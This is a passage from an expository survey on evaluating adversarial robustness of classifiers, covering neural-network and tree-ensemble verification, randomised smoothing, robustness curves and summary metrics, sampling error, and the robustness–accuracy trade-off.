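Linear bounds are tighter than intervals because they preserve information about how each unit depends on the input. At ε = 0.1, the value of x₁ + x₂ − 1 runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Over that range, h₂ never exceeds the line ½(x₁ + x₂) − 0.4. Substituting this line for h₂ shows that the margin is at least ½(x₁ + x₂) − 0.3, which is at least 0.1. This proves that the margin stays positive, which the intervals could not prove. Modern verifiers propagate such linear bounds through all the layers of a network.

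### Complete verification and its cost

A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time. One way to do this is to split the problem wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. In the tiny network only h₂ is uncertain, so there are two cases, and after the split plain intervals are enough for both. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at least 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.1. If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the margin is also at least 0.1.

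This strategy is called branch and bound. Other complete verifiers pass the whole network to a general-purpose solver, with an on/off variable for each uncertain ReLU. In both approaches, each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so 20 can give about a million cases and 100 can give about 10³⁰. Good bounds settle many cases early, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites a proof that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. *Veriphi* (2026) describes solver-based methods as exact but poor at scaling, and methods based on abstract interpretation or linear bounds as more scalable.

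Recent results show how much the gap between the two limits depends on the network. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests PGD and several verifiers on 14 small image classifiers under ℓ2 budgets. Its new verifier describes more closely the shape an ℓ2 ball takes after passing through a layer, and combines this description with branch and bound. The table gives results for four of the networks as percentages of test images.

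| Network | ℓ2 budget | Survived attack | Proved, new verifier | Proved, best earlier verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 63.5 |
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98 | 86.5 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5 | 49 | 13.5 |

The two networks at the top are among nine that were trained to keep the Lipschitz constant small. This constant limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. For all nine, the robust accuracy measured by attack is at most 2 percentage points above the proven robust accuracy. For the five networks trained without this restriction, the gap ranges from 2 to 14.5 points. The earlier verifiers left about half of the images undecided for CNN-A-Adv, so most of its apparent lack of robustness was due to the verifiers.

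These budgets are small. The ℓ2 budget of 32/255 is a quarter of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. The new verifier still took an average of 49 seconds per image on CNN-A-Adv.

### The largest networks verified

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what verifiers can handle. Tools receive a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and they score 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe benchmarks with networks of very different sizes:

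| Benchmark | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small photographs in 100 classes |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | indoor scenes under small camera movements |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | database and video-streaming software |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | ImageNet photographs |

The VGG-16 benchmark shows that parameter count alone can mislead about how hard a network is to verify. Its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values, and results on the easy tasks are a poor guide to results on the hard ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 194 NN4Sys properties. Those networks have up to 37 million parameters, but at most 308 of their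 inputs vary. On MetaRoom, the same tool settled 99% of the cases, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples.

The organisers of several benchmarks in the competition remove easy cases, so success rates there are not robust accuracies. For the vision transformers, they dropped images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded and images that a simple verifier could certify. These transformers are also much smaller than ordinary ones, with an accuracy of about 60%, and their perturbation budget is 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255. For the most robust CIFAR-10 models at the usual budget, the published figures come from attacks.

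Verifiers can contain bugs. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed counterexample only if running the network on it confirms the error. One benchmark contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find with PGD, so any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug.

### Verifying decision trees

A single decision tree is easy to verify. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space, and the label is stable if every leaf whose box overlaps the perturbation region gives the same label. Large collections of trees that vote are much harder to verify, because the only perturbations that make some trees wrong may also make others right.

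*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example with three trees that use one feature. The feature's value is 11 and the correct label is +1. An attacker can change the value by up to 2, to anything between 9 and 13.

| Tree | Threshold | Label for values from 9 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −1 up to 10, then +1 |
| 2 | 12 | +1 up to 12, then −1 |
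| 3 | 17 | +1 throughout |

An attacker can fool tree 1 by lowering the value and tree 2 by raising it, but cannot do both at once. The majority vote is therefore always +1, even though two of the three trees are unstable.

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents a verifier called Silva that handles such cases. Silva starts with the whole perturbation region as one box and computes the range of possible scores for each label. In the example, +1 may receive one to three votes, so the result is uncertain. Silva then cuts the box along the thresholds of one tree. Trees 2 and 3 vote for +1 on values from 9 to 10, and trees 1 and 3 do so on values above 10. Both pieces have a majority for +1, which completes the proof. If a piece cannot receive the original label, every input in it is a counterexample. If a piece is still uncertain,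 Silva cuts it along the thresholds of the next tree.

Under ℓ∞ the perturbation region is a box, and the thresholds cut it into smaller boxes, so boxes represent every piece exactly and Silva is complete. The number of pieces can still grow very quickly, so Ranzato and Zanella limited the analysis to one second per image in their main test. That test used random forests on MNIST and let each pixel change by only one of its 255 brightness steps.

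| Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Stability | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 91.3% | 28.4% | 0.8 s |
| 25 | 25 | 96.2% | 39.4% | 29 s |
| 50 | 25 | 96.5% | 43.1% ± 1.5 | 874 s |

The ± 1.5 in the bottom row accounts for undecided images, so stability on this test set is between 41.6% and 44.6%. Silva also reports predictions in four groups, according to whether they are correct and whether they are stable. The forest of 50 trees is wrong but stable on only 0.1% of images, so its stability and robust accuracy are almost the same. It is correct but unstable on more than half of the images, under perturbations that change each pixel by at most 0.4% of the brightness range.

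Gradient-boosted trees, another type of tree model, did far better on the same task. A model with 100 trees of depth 10 had an accuracy of 96.2% and a robust accuracy of 93.0%. But on measurements from electric motors, Ranzato and Zanella found random forests more stable than boosted trees. For one boosted model on the motor data, the computation took less than 30 seconds per input on 99.79% of the test inputs but about 23 minutes on the slowest one.

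Calzavara and colleagues avoid the problem by training trees that are easy to verify. Their *large-spread* condition requires any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than twice the budget apart. Under this condition, a change to one feature can cross a threshold in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and an attacker can add them together. In the example, thresholds 10 and 12 violate the condition for a budget of 2, while 12 and 17 satisfy it.

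The verifier only has to find the smallest perturbation that fools each tree and check whether the attacker can fool a majority within the perturbation budget. Suppose there are five trees, and the three easiest to fool need perturbations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Fooling all three takes a perturbation of 0.6 under ℓ∞ (the largest change), 1.3 under ℓ1 (the sum of the changes) and √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 0.78 under ℓ2. With a budget of 1, the attack succeeds under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but fails under ℓ1.

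Calzavara and colleagues compared this method with Silva on forests of 101 trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The new verifier checked the whole test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds. Silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided, 166 of which remained undecided even with ten minutes for each image.

The two verifiers worked on different forests, so the gain in speed comes partly from restricting the model. Here the restriction did not reduce accuracy, which was 0.99 for both forests, and robust accuracy at a budget of 0.015 rose to 0.94 from somewhere between 0.62 and 0.72. On REWEMA, a malware dataset, robust accuracy at the same budget rose from 0.78 to 0.88, but accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

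### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives proofs for networks of any size, because it needs only their predictions. It changes the classifier, however. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p under the noise, it stays the most common one for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

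R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the formula to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

The formula is easiest to understand for a flat decision boundary at distance *d* from the input. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ. A noisy copy therefore stays on the same side as the input with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p gives d = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the input straight to the boundary, a distance of *d*, lowers this probability to one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for the same p, no other boundary shape allows a smaller perturbation to bring the probability down to one half.

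For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and the network labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image "frog". The true probability of "frog" is then at least 0.990, with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.990) is 2.33, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, which exceeds RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the lower limit on the probability were 0.9, the radius would be only 0.32.

Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, here 0.1%, because it is based on a random sample. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Certifying a single image also takes 100,000 predictions. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

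The formula gives no certificate if p is one half or less. A version that also uses the runner-up's probability can sometimes still give one. It multiplies σ by half the difference between the two values of Φ⁻¹. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.14.

### Average certified radius

Many papers on randomised smoothing reduce the results to one number, the average certified radius, with a radius of zero for misclassified inputs. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using it. Their simplest objection uses a constant classifier like model C. On a test set with two equally common classes, it is wrong on half of the inputs, but its label never changes under noise, so p is 1 on the other half. They compare it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 for the correct label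 on every input. With σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, the average radius depends on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | about 1.9 | about 1.3 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and at the usual 100,000 the constant classifier, which is useless, is far ahead. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, we cannot be sure from the sample that p is exactly 1, so the radius is limited to about 3.8σ. As the number of copies increased further, the constant classifier's average radius would grow without limit.

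Progress on easy inputs also raises the average radius. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an input's radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the best average radius on CIFAR-10 did worse on hard images than simple training with Gaussian noise. They then set a new record for the average radius, partly by discarding hard images during training. Seven of ten earlier papers that claimed the best results had relied on the average radius alone, without an improvement at every radius.

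Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p over the test set. For a given σ and number of noisy copies, this distribution determines the share of inputs certified at any radius, so readers can choose how to weigh easy inputs against hard ones.

### Sampling error

Attacks and proofs put limits on robust accuracy for a particular test set. The robust accuracy on all the inputs that the classifier might meet is uncertain for another reason, which is that the test set is only a sample. If *n* independent test inputs give a share *p*, the usual 95% interval is approximately

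p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a robust accuracy of 0.5 measured on 1,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.5 ± 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin is about 7 points with 200 inputs and about 1 point with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from undecided inputs. In the example with 1,000 inputs, robust accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.60 on the test set, but the range for the wider population is about 0.42 to 0.63. A better verifier or attack could narrow the original range but would not remove the 3 points that sampling error adds at each end.

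Many published differences are smaller than 3 points, and some are too small even for the larger test sets behind them:

- On REWEMA, with a budget of 0.005 and 101 trees, Calzavara and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0.88 for the ordinary forest and 0.89 for the large-spread one. The test set has about 1,880 inputs, which gives an interval of ± 1.5 points.
- For forests of 25 trees with depth 25, Ranzato and Zanella report a stability of 31.7% with one voting rule and 31.8% with another. The interval for 10,000 images is ± 0.9 points.
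- Chiu and colleagues prove 51% of images robust for one CIFAR-10 network and 49.5% for another. All their percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test images and an interval of ± 7 points.
- The loss of about half a point of accuracy that Robey and colleagues found for probabilistically robust training is hardly larger than the interval of each figure, which is about ± 0.5 points.

The percentage of test images left undecided between attack and proof has no sampling error, because both limits come from the same images. When 63.5% of them survive the attack and 49% are proven robust, exactly 14.5% are undecided.

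Two models tested on the same inputs can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because only the inputs on which they differ matter. Suppose one model is robust on 520 of 1,000 inputs and another on 500. If only the first is robust on 40 inputs and only the second on 20, the difference is 2 points, plus or minus 1.5, which is fairly good evidence that the first is better. If those counts are 160 and 140, the difference is still 2 points, but the uncertainty is plus or minus 3.4. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the totals.

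The interval also leaves out differences between training runs. Ranzato and Zanella used their verifier, Silva, to repeat an experiment done with an earlier verifier, VoTE, training forests of 50 trees with the same settings. Robust accuracy was 17.8% with Silva and 14.2% with VoTE, each on 10,000 images. Sampling error is less than 1 point for either figure, and Ranzato and Zanella could not explain the difference. The two forests were trained separately, and a single run of each cannot show how much of the 3.6-point difference was due to chance in training.

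## Comparing models over all budgets

The robustness curve shows, for every budget ε, the share of test inputs whose adversarial distance exceeds ε, so robust accuracy at one budget is a single point on it. The curve starts at the model's test accuracy, because misclassified inputs have an adversarial distance of zero, and never rises as ε grows. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed using it instead of measures taken at one budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommended plotting a similar curve up to the budget at which accuracy reaches zero, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used such curves because results at a few chosen budgets may not fully reflect how a model behaves.

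In the running example, model A's curve starts at 0.9, drops to 0.3 by ε = 0.07, stays there until 0.30, and reaches zero at 0.50. Model B's curve stays at 0.8 until 0.08, then falls steeply to zero at 0.15. The curves cross twice. A is higher at budgets below 0.02, and B is higher from 0.03 to 0.12. Both are at 0.3 between 0.12 and 0.13, and after that A is higher again.

### The area under the curve

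The obvious way to turn the curve into one number is to take the area under it. Let dᵢ be the adversarial distance of input i. On a test set of n inputs, input i adds 1/n to the height of the curve from ε = 0 to ε = dᵢ and nothing beyond that, so it contributes a strip of area dᵢ/n. Adding the strips gives

area = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n,

which is the mean adversarial distance with errors counted as zero. It is 0.147 for A and 0.094 for B.

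The area also equals accuracy multiplied by the mean distance over the correct inputs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) therefore argues that areas are not fairly comparable between models with different accuracy. This objection matters more for studying robustness separately from accuracy than for finding out how many inputs a model will get right.

Computing the area only up to a largest budget T has the same effect as capping the distances at T, so the ranking depends on T. B has the larger area when T is between 0.045 and about 0.22, and A has the larger area for all other values of T. Comparing models by area therefore removes the need to choose a single budget but still requires choosing a range of budgets.

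The range of budgets can also start above zero. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), a study of classifiers that learn from a stream of examples, averages accuracy under attack over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35. Over that range, A would average 0.29 and B 0.18. This average leaves out all budgets below 0.05, including those at which B is more accurate than A.

### Curves that cross in practice

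Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for only one budget, five for a few, and five considered budgets extensively. They also used PGD to measure the robustness curves of small CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four training methods.

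| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Training on a robust loss | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin training with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin training for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one point, but it falls behind the two middle methods by far more than sampling error. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. The models are old and weak by current standards (at 8/255, two of them do worse than a constant classifier), so the table shows that rankings can change with the budget, but not how often they do.

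Risse and colleagues also proved that there is no general limit on how often curves can cross. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, they construct a dataset and two classifiers with perfect accuracy, such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. The inputs lie on a line, with one class on the left and the other on the right. One classifier has its threshold near the left group and the other near the right group. The short distances to the first threshold therefore come from the left group and those to the second from the right group, so the two curves can be shaped almost independently.

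Changing the norm can create or remove a crossing. For a linear classifier with weights w, the distance is the score divided by a norm of w, so switching norms only stretches the curve horizontally, by an amount that depends on the weights and differs between classifiers. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

A curve can also show that training targeted one budget. On two datasets, Risse and colleagues found that a model's curve changed slope at about the budget used in training. This could mean that training had moved the decision boundary just far enough for many inputs to pass at that budget. Model B's curve has this shape, since six of its eight correctly classified points lie between 0.11 and 0.15 from the boundary. A developer whose model is benchmarked only at a budget of 0.1 has no reason to move the boundary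 further from those points.

### Ranking thirty models by their whole curves

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al.) is the largest recent comparison of whole curves. It evaluates 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 (labelled C1 to C20) and 10 for ImageNet (I1 to I10), on 1,000 images each under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

To estimate the distances, they combined several attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. A selection procedure started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack most improved AttackBench's optimality score per unit of computation. They built the combinations on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The largest combination uses 12,000 passes through the network per image. The table compares it with AutoAttack on the 13 test models, and a lower measured robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

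| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The gain is clearest under ℓ2. At a budget of 3.0, the ImageNet model I3 had a robust accuracy of 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the new combination. At the usual ℓ2 budget, a smaller combination with 4,000 passes was at least as strong on all 13 models as AutoAttack, which used up to about 7,000. Under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack remains slightly better at the usual budget.

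The comparison over the whole curve may be somewhat unfair to AutoAttack, which works at one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where a curve flattens out as it falls, these lines lie above it and make the attack look weaker than it is. Unlike AutoAttack, the new combinations contain only attacks that use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that these combinations do not faithfully evaluate models with unhelpful gradients.

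To rank the models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues defined a defence frontier. For each image, they take the largest adversarial distance that any of the models achieves. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. A model's Defense Optimality Index is

index = area under the model's curve / area under the frontier's curve.

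Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Every model's curve has also reached zero by then, so the area under it equals the model's mean adversarial distance, with errors counted as zero. The denominator is the same for every model, so the index ranks models exactly as this mean distance does and has the same weaknesses. If the pool contained a constant classifier such as C, the frontier would never reach zero and the index would be undefined.

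A model's rank can change greatly with the norm, which a single overall ranking would hide. C6, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, with an index of 87.7%, but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. C8, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ranks first under ℓ1 and third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞.

### How much the ranking depends on the budget

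Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by their results under AutoAttack at each of ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking across the budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Yet they report only one pair of models, I1 and I3, whose curves cross beyond the usual ℓ∞ budget.

These findings are partly compatible. Nine of the ten budgets come from percentiles of the measured distances, so the range also covers budgets below the usual one. Many of the changes in rank may occur at these smaller budgets, as when model B overtakes model A at 0.03. The ranking depends mostly on accuracy at very small budgets and can depend on a few images at very large ones.

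The published scores suggest that other pairs also cross beyond the usual budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, I3 ranks first with a robust accuracy of 54.1%, and I9 has 54.0%. By the index, I9 ranks first with 83.9% and I3 ranks fourth with 75.0%, which means that I9's mean distance is about 12% larger. If I3 stayed at least level with I9 at every larger budget, all of I9's advantage would have to come from budgets below 4/255. I9 would need to lead there by more than 6 percentage points on average, then lose the whole lead at 4/255. It is more likely that I9 overtakes I3 beyond 4/255. Scionis and colleagues may not have counted this as a crossing because I3's lead at 4/255 is a single image.

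### Subtracting chance

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, proposed the accuracy-robustness area. It counts only the part of the area that lies above the accuracy of a naive classifier:

accuracy-robustness area = ∫ (robust accuracy at ε − chance) dε, from ε = 0 to S,

where S is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to chance. If the curve falls in a roughly straight line, this is about ½ × S × (accuracy − chance). The measure rewards both high accuracy and a slow decline, and it gives a constant classifier a score of zero when the classes are equally common. In the running example, where chance is 0.5, it gives 0.014 for A, 0.028 for B and 0 for C. A's three distant points no longer help it, because its curve is below chance by the time they matter.

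A model with a larger area can still be less robust at a given perturbation budget. Woods and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, measuring perturbations by their ℓ2 size divided by the square root of the number of colour values. One network had an accuracy of 90.9% and an area of 0.0124, and the other had an accuracy of 68.4% and an area of 0.0197. The less accurate network is more robust only beyond about 0.013, which corresponds to an ordinary ℓ2 size of 0.72. At RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the more accurate network is still more robust, despite its much smaller area.

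### Requiring a usable level of accuracy

A model that is right 30% of the time may be above chance and still be useless. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a machine that sorts post, where an error rate above 5% might cost a business more than the machine saves. Their measure counts the area only while accuracy is at or above a threshold τ:

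expected viable performance = ∫ (robust accuracy at ε) dε, from ε = 0 to D,

where D is the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ. It rewards a model for staying usable and ignores everything after that. The best model depends on the threshold:

| Threshold τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.026 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.088 | infinite |

McCoppin and colleagues found the same pattern with four CIFAR-10 networks. An ordinarily trained network was best for thresholds above about 95%. A network trained against small perturbations was best between 85% and 95%, and networks trained against larger perturbations were best below 85%.

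For users who have no threshold in mind, McCoppin and colleagues suggest 75% for two classes and 25% for ten. Both are well above chance, which matters because the constant classifier in the bottom row of the table never falls below τ = 0.5 and so gets an infinite score. The sharp cut-off also causes problems at other thresholds. With τ = 0.8, model B scores 0.064, but a single extra mistake on the unaltered test points would reduce its score to zero. McCoppin and colleagues mention softer thresholds as future work.

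### Scores that use the model's confidence

The summaries so far depend only on whether predictions are right. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, also use the model's confidence. For each image, let F(z) be the smallest lead that the true class's probability has over the next class under perturbations of size z, with negative leads counted as zero. Then

adversarial hypervolume = average of F(z) for z from 0 to ε,

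averaged again over the test images. The measure rewards a model whose confidence in the right answer declines slowly. Guo and colleagues wanted it to distinguish between models with nearly equal robust accuracy. It still needs a largest budget, and they use the standard ones.

The lead can't exceed 1, and it is zero once an attack succeeds, so the hypervolume is at most the area under the robustness curve up to ε, divided by ε. A model approaches this limit as it becomes more confident, even if it classifies no more inputs correctly. Guo and colleagues observed this problem when they removed artificially generated images from the training data of their own CIFAR-10 model. Under ℓ∞ attacks, its robust accuracy fell from 54.7% to 40.8% and its accuracy from 90.2% to 86.6%, but its hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They attribute the rise to overconfidence and conclude that evaluators need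 both measures.

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use confidence to avoid attacks altogether. They want to estimate the mean ℓ2 adversarial distance with errors counted as zero, over the whole population of inputs and not just a test set. An image generator supplies new labelled images, and each image needs one pass through the classifier:

GREAT Score = average of √(π/2) × max(lead of the true class, 0).

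The lead is again a difference between two confidence values, each from 0 to 1, and √(π/2) is about 1.25. The method was roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack. It also works on commercial services that return only confidence values. Li and colleagues used it to test six services that classify faces by gender.

The score is not a lower limit on the mean distance for every classifier, although Li and colleagues present it as a guaranteed one. In the toy task with bright lines, the classifier that adds up the pixels is correct on every image. If it always reported full confidence, its score would be 1.25, but its ℓ2 adversarial distance is only 0.05. The limit is valid if the lead changes by at most about 0.8 per unit of ℓ2 distance, but computing the score does not involve checking this condition.

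Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between GREAT Score and robust accuracy on RobustBench was 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. A model with a robust accuracy of 66.4% scored 0.275, higher than the 0.227 of a model with 77.2%. Li and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.90 by rescaling the models' outputs so that the ranking agreed as closely as possible with the distances found by an attack. The adjusted score therefore requires an attack, at least on the models used for the adjustment.

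### When one budget is enough

A defender of fixed budgets can reply that comparing models over all budgets is unnecessary if the threat is known. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, robust accuracy at 0.1 is exactly the share of inputs that the model will get right in the worst case. B is then the better model, with 0.6 against A's 0.3, and A's larger area is irrelevant.

Sun and colleagues list two randomised smoothing models for CIFAR-10 that share a training method but use different amounts of noise. The model with more noise has the higher average certified radius, 0.815 against 0.562, but it certifies only 37.2% of the images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 58.8% for the other. At a radius of 1.0, it certifies 31.0% and the other certifies 0%. As an alternative to the average, Sun and colleagues suggest choosing a radius of interest and then looking for the best model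 at that radius.

The reply is sound, but the usual budgets seldom come from a known threat. Croce and colleagues took RobustBench's budgets from earlier papers, reasoning that perturbations of this size leave the true label unchanged. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that this reason would support other values equally well, and suggests that the choices may be purely empirical. *RoBIC* (2021), another benchmark, calls such budgets arbitrary.

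The data can at least set an upper limit on the budget. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Perturbation regions of different classes start to overlap when the budget reaches half these distances, about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and 9/255 for the traffic signs. A budget of 8/255 is therefore well below the limit for CIFAR-10 but almost at the limit for the traffic signs. The true limit may be lower still. Risse and colleagues consider a budget of 0.3 reasonable for MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues found that changes of this size can turn some digits into others for human readers.

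If the budget is uncertain, an evaluator can give each possible budget a probability and calculate the expected robust accuracy. McCoppin and colleagues start from this idea. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is the expected value when that budget is certain, and the area under the robust accuracy curve from 0 to T, divided by T, is the expected value when all budgets in that range are equally likely. For example, if 0.1 and 0.2 are the only possible budgets and are equally likely, A and B both have an expected robust accuracy of 0.3. B is better if 0.1 is more likely, and A is better if 0.2 is more likely.

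If one model's curve lies above the other's at every budget, the two can be compared without probabilities. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Under ℓ∞, C9's curve after 4,000 passes per image was already below C6's after 12,000. More passes could only lower C9's curve further, so they rejected C9 without running the remaining 8,000. The rejection holds only for these attacks, because a stronger attack might still lower C6's curve below C9's.

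## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

At a budget of 0.1, model B is more robust than model A but less accurate. The example does not show whether a better model could match A's accuracy and B's robust accuracy at once. Researchers disagree about this for real tasks, partly because "robustness costs accuracy" can mean four different things:

- No classifier can be both accurate and robust on the task.
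- The most accurate classifier is not the most robust one, so beyond some point a gain in robustness costs accuracy.
- A classifier that is good at both exists, but finding it takes more data than developers have.
- The data are sufficient, but present training methods fail to find it.

The remedies differ. More images would help with a shortage of data, for instance, but not with classes that overlap.

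### Overlapping perturbation regions

If two equally common inputs of opposite classes are a distance of 1 apart, a classifier can be robust at both only if ε is below 0.5. At 0.5 or more, the midpoint lies in both perturbation regions, so any label it receives is wrong for one of the inputs. Below 0.5, a boundary halfway between the inputs makes the classifier robust at both.

A limit on robust accuracy is not yet a trade-off, however:

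| Budget | Best accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Can one classifier have both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| From 0.5 to just under 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0.5 | No |

Suppose two equally likely inputs have different labels and are a distance of 1 apart. With a perturbation budget of 0.6, a classifier whose boundary is 0.9 from one input and 0.1 from the other has an accuracy of 1 and a robust accuracy of 0.5, and no classifier does better on either measure. Accuracy and robust accuracy begin to conflict at a budget of 1, when each input can be perturbed into the other. A classifier that labels both inputs correctly then has a robust accuracy of 0, while a constant classifier has 0.5 on both measures. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) use two points within the budget of each other in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, adapting the example from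 *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019).

Robustness and accuracy do not conflict under the margin condition that Suggala and colleagues used, which says that practically no inputs lie within the perturbation budget of the most accurate classifier's boundary. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the loss of accuracy is limited if a few inputs do lie there. If 2% of inputs do, the most robust classifier is at most 2 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate one.

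### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after a perturbation smaller than r. This classifier gives every point the label of the nearest class. A point less than r from an input is less than r from that input's class and more than r from every other class, so it gets the right label.

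They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses some of ImageNet's classes. The last column gives half of the smaller distance, which is the radius at which the perturbation regions around images of different classes start to overlap.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test and training image | Regions overlap from |
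|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

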